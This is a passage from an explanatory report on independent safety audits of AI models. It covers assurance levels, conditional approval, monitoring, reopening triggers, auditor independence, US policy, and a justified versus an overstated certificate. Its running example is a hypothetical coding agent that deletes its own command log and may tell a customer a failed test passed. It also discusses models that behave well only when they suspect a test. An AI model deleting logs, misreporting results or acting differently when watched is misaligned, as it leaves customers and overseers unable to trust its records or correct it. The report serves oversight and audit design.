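If a company refuses access, a safety auditor should treat the refusal as a reason to withhold support, but not as proof that the model is dangerous. Under financial auditing standards, auditors who can't get evidence from a company's managers normally qualify their opinion, disclaim one or resign. They give an adverse opinion only if they have evidence that the accounts are wrong. Brundage and colleagues want safety auditors to go further and draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, although they cite the same financial standards as a precedent.

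The certificate should give a separate verdict on each claim about the coding agent, whereas financial auditors give a single opinion on the accounts as a whole. An overall verdict of "qualified" would not show that one claim is well supported and another is undecided.

### What an assurance level adds

A verdict doesn't show how deeply the auditors looked. Accountants therefore distinguish reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, from limited assurance, which follows a lighter review. For AI, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits. The costs below are rough estimates:

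| Level | Duration | Main access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several versions, a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, internal records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
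| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside the models, authority to examine any part of the company | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They concede that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under the standards of some other industries.

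The levels mainly measure how much the auditors have to take the company's word for, not the chance that a claim about the model is false. At AAL-1, one of the paper's sample conclusions is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Accountants use the same negative wording for limited assurance. The full sample also gives the length of the test and the type of access, but it leaves out two things readers would need to weigh the result: the number of attempts and how often the method finds such abilities.

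Brundage and colleagues expect unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques to remain even at AAL-3. An auditor with full access to a company could still be unable to tell whether Mythos 5.1 behaves well only when it suspects a test. A certificate should therefore state both the assurance level and the error level.

The levels also lack a stopping rule. They specify how long an audit typically takes, but not what evidence would complete it. However, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set criteria for sufficient evidence in advance and to register their test plans before seeing results.

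### Approval with conditions

A supported claim often holds only under certain conditions, and the auditors can make those conditions part of the approval. The simplest condition is a limit on how the model is used. For example, the coding agent's certificate can cover only customers who use the protected storage and, where they need it, the separate test server. Ordinary software should enforce such limits where possible, because a customer may never read the certificate.

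The company can also release the agent in stages. Suppose a fault damages files in 1 of 1,000 runs, and the company takes a week to notice. At a million runs a day, the fault damages files in about 7,000 runs. If the company starts with customers who make a total of 1,000 runs a day, the fault damages files in about seven runs. A month at that first stage also has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, provided someone would recognize it.

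The auditors should specify in advance what has to happen before each expansion. Otherwise, the company will probably expand on the planned date whatever the first stage has shown.

Monitoring is the third kind of condition. The permission system can record every attempt to delete the log, so the company can count attempts without trusting the agent or a second AI model. Since nearly full disks are common in customers' runs, the auditors should expect about 13 attempts per 1,000 runs and state this prediction in the certificate. Otherwise, the company might treat the first hundred attempts as an emergency, or get used to them and overlook attempts with another cause.

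### What should reopen the case

If no independent safeguard contains a behavior, such as an attack on an outside computer, a single recurrence should reopen the case. Blocked deletion attempts do no immediate harm, so the auditors can wait for evidence that something has changed. They could watch the runs with plenty of disk space, where they saw no deletions, and start with an imaginary $1, betting run by run that the rate of attempts is 3 in 1,000 rather than the limit of 1 in 1,000. They would reopen the case when the $1 had grown to $20, which takes five attempts in the first 1,000 such runs or 21 in the first 10,000. If the true rate is within the limit, the chance of ever reopening by mistake is at most 5%.

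A new anomaly that could have the same cause should also reopen the investigation, even if it happens only once. For example, if the agent tells a customer that a test passed when it failed, the auditors have to reconsider whether it deleted its log to hide mistakes.

A change to the model should also reopen the investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose "live" certificates, which are flagged or downgraded as soon as an important assumption no longer holds. They note that there is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be to count. Since further training can change behavior drastically, it seems safest to count any further training, along with new tools or permissions. Companies should announce such changes, but auditors can also use automated tools to look for changes in a model's characteristic responses.

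The last trigger for reopening the investigation is a new way to determine what caused the behavior. For example, the company might release training records, or researchers might find a reliable way to suppress a model's recognition of tests. Later auditors can use such advances only if the company has kept the original transcripts and the exact model version, so the certificate should require the company to keep both.

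In each case, the affected claim should lapse automatically until the auditors review it. If someone at the company has to decide whether to reopen the case, that person will be under the same pressure that ended the first investigation.

However, monitoring catches only the problems it was set up to detect. The permission system will record an attempt to delete the log, but not a misleading summary the agent sends to a customer. Experts disagree about how much monitoring can achieve. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors have to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt replied that sampling random conversations doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, and together they are a reason to have people read some ordinary runs without a list of things to look for.

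### How audits end in practice

In practice, a pre-release audit usually ends because the release date has arrived. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch and often had only days for testing, whereas aviation certification takes months.

Time matters more for agents, because each run can be long. If the coding agent works for eight hours per run, 3,000 runs take 24,000 hours. Auditors who can run 100 copies at once will finish in ten days. If the company's usage limits allow only ten copies, the runs will take 100 days, and a two-week audit will end undecided however the model behaves. Brundage and colleagues list very low usage limits among evaluators' practical problems, along with companies updating the model during the test, which invalidates earlier results.

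Evaluators also rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a company had trained the model. Government institutes in the UK and the US sometimes got more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. According to Krywko, evaluators at Anthropic would get about the same access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors who share an office with the staff may come to share their views.

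More than 100 researchers and other experts signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They think an evaluator's organization shouldn't belong to an AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. They also want companies to bring in several organizations and let them publish their disagreements. These conditions would make auditors more independent, but auditors could still run out of time.

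Philanthropy and the AI companies themselves provide most of the money for outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may end up approving whatever it does. An auditor's next contract might depend on the result even if the current fee doesn't. They suggest payment by insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy, but note that there is little evidence yet on how well these work. AVERI has also had to find donors, who include an insurance startup and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

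METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face also depended on OpenAI for computing credits. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

The company also decides what to do with the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, so the share left unaddressed is probably lower. But a customer who reads such a report usually can't tell whether the company has fixed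 the problem.

### What the White House accord and state laws require

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a set of safety commitments. They are voluntary, and Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). The accord had no dates at first. In December, the White House published deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

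| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The minimum standards cover the companies' controls, not the quality of the audits. Stan notes that the pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day and its board committee meets a month later, the auditor will have had time for at most an AAL-1 engagement.

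Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes the methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

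However, the Illinois auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which requires the developer to follow its own safety framework. A developer could comply with a framework that requires little testing. The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The coding agent's deletions would almost certainly fall outside it.

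The audit provisions contain no rule about how much evidence is enough. They require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which don't yet exist for AI. If auditors borrowed standards from finance, they would also adopt the four opinions and the rule that a lack of time doesn't excuse weak evidence. The provisions also don't make a serious incident grounds for a new audit, although developers must report one to the state within 72 hours.

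California's new laws concern who may audit AI. SB 813 requires a state agency to certify independent verification organizations by January 2028, though the framework is voluntary, according to a California State Senate press release. A second law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

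Neither the accord's deadlines nor the Illinois audit provisions state when an audit may stop. California has left its audit standards and procedures to working groups, which could still write a stopping rule. The groups could start by requiring auditors to state in advance what evidence would support each claim, and to report a claim as undecided if they don't get that evidence.

### Two certificates for the coding agent

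The two certificates below describe the same audit, but one overstates the results. Nearly every line of the overstated certificate begins with a true statement, such as that the observed deletion rate was below the limit.

| Item | Justified | Overstated | What is wrong with the overstated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Version 2.3 with the listed settings and tools | The company's coding agent | It covers versions that nobody tested |
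| Permitted use | Unattended work with the log in protected storage and, for customers who rely on tests, a separate test server | Unattended work on customers' software | It leaves out the safeguards that made approval possible |
| Main claim | Supported: customers will have a complete record of the agent's commands, apart from entries that a storage administrator deletes or the supplier loses | The agent keeps a complete log | It credits the agent with what the storage does |
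| Deletion rate | Undecided: 2 deletions in 3,000 runs, so the rate could be as high as 2.1 in 1,000 in similar runs and higher in use, where full disks are more common | Supported: 0.67 deletions per 1,000 runs, below the limit of 1 | It treats the observed rate as the true rate |
| Error level | 5%, for the deletion rate only | 95% confidence that the agent is safe | It turns a property of one test into a probability of safety |
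| Access | Outputs, written reasoning and settings, but no training records | Full cooperation from the company | Cooperation isn't access |
| Methods | 3,000 runs, and a search that found 16 of 20 planted behaviors but has no record with rare triggers | 3,000 runs and extensive red-teaming | Readers can't tell what the search would have missed |
| Not tested | Whether the agent overwrites backups | (No entry) | Silence looks like a clean result |
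| Unexplained behaviors | Log deletion, probably triggered by a nearly full disk, with an unknown cause; one switched-off test, not reproduced; five other failures, each seen once | Two deletions caused by low disk space, now resolved | It presents a trigger as the cause and omits six failures |
| Expiry | After six months, or at once if the company changes the model, tools or permissions, or if a listed trigger occurs | None | The model will change, but the certificate won't |

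A bank with only the overstated certificate could reasonably keep the log on an ordinary disk. Whenever that disk was nearly full, the bank would lose the log in about 1 run in 15.
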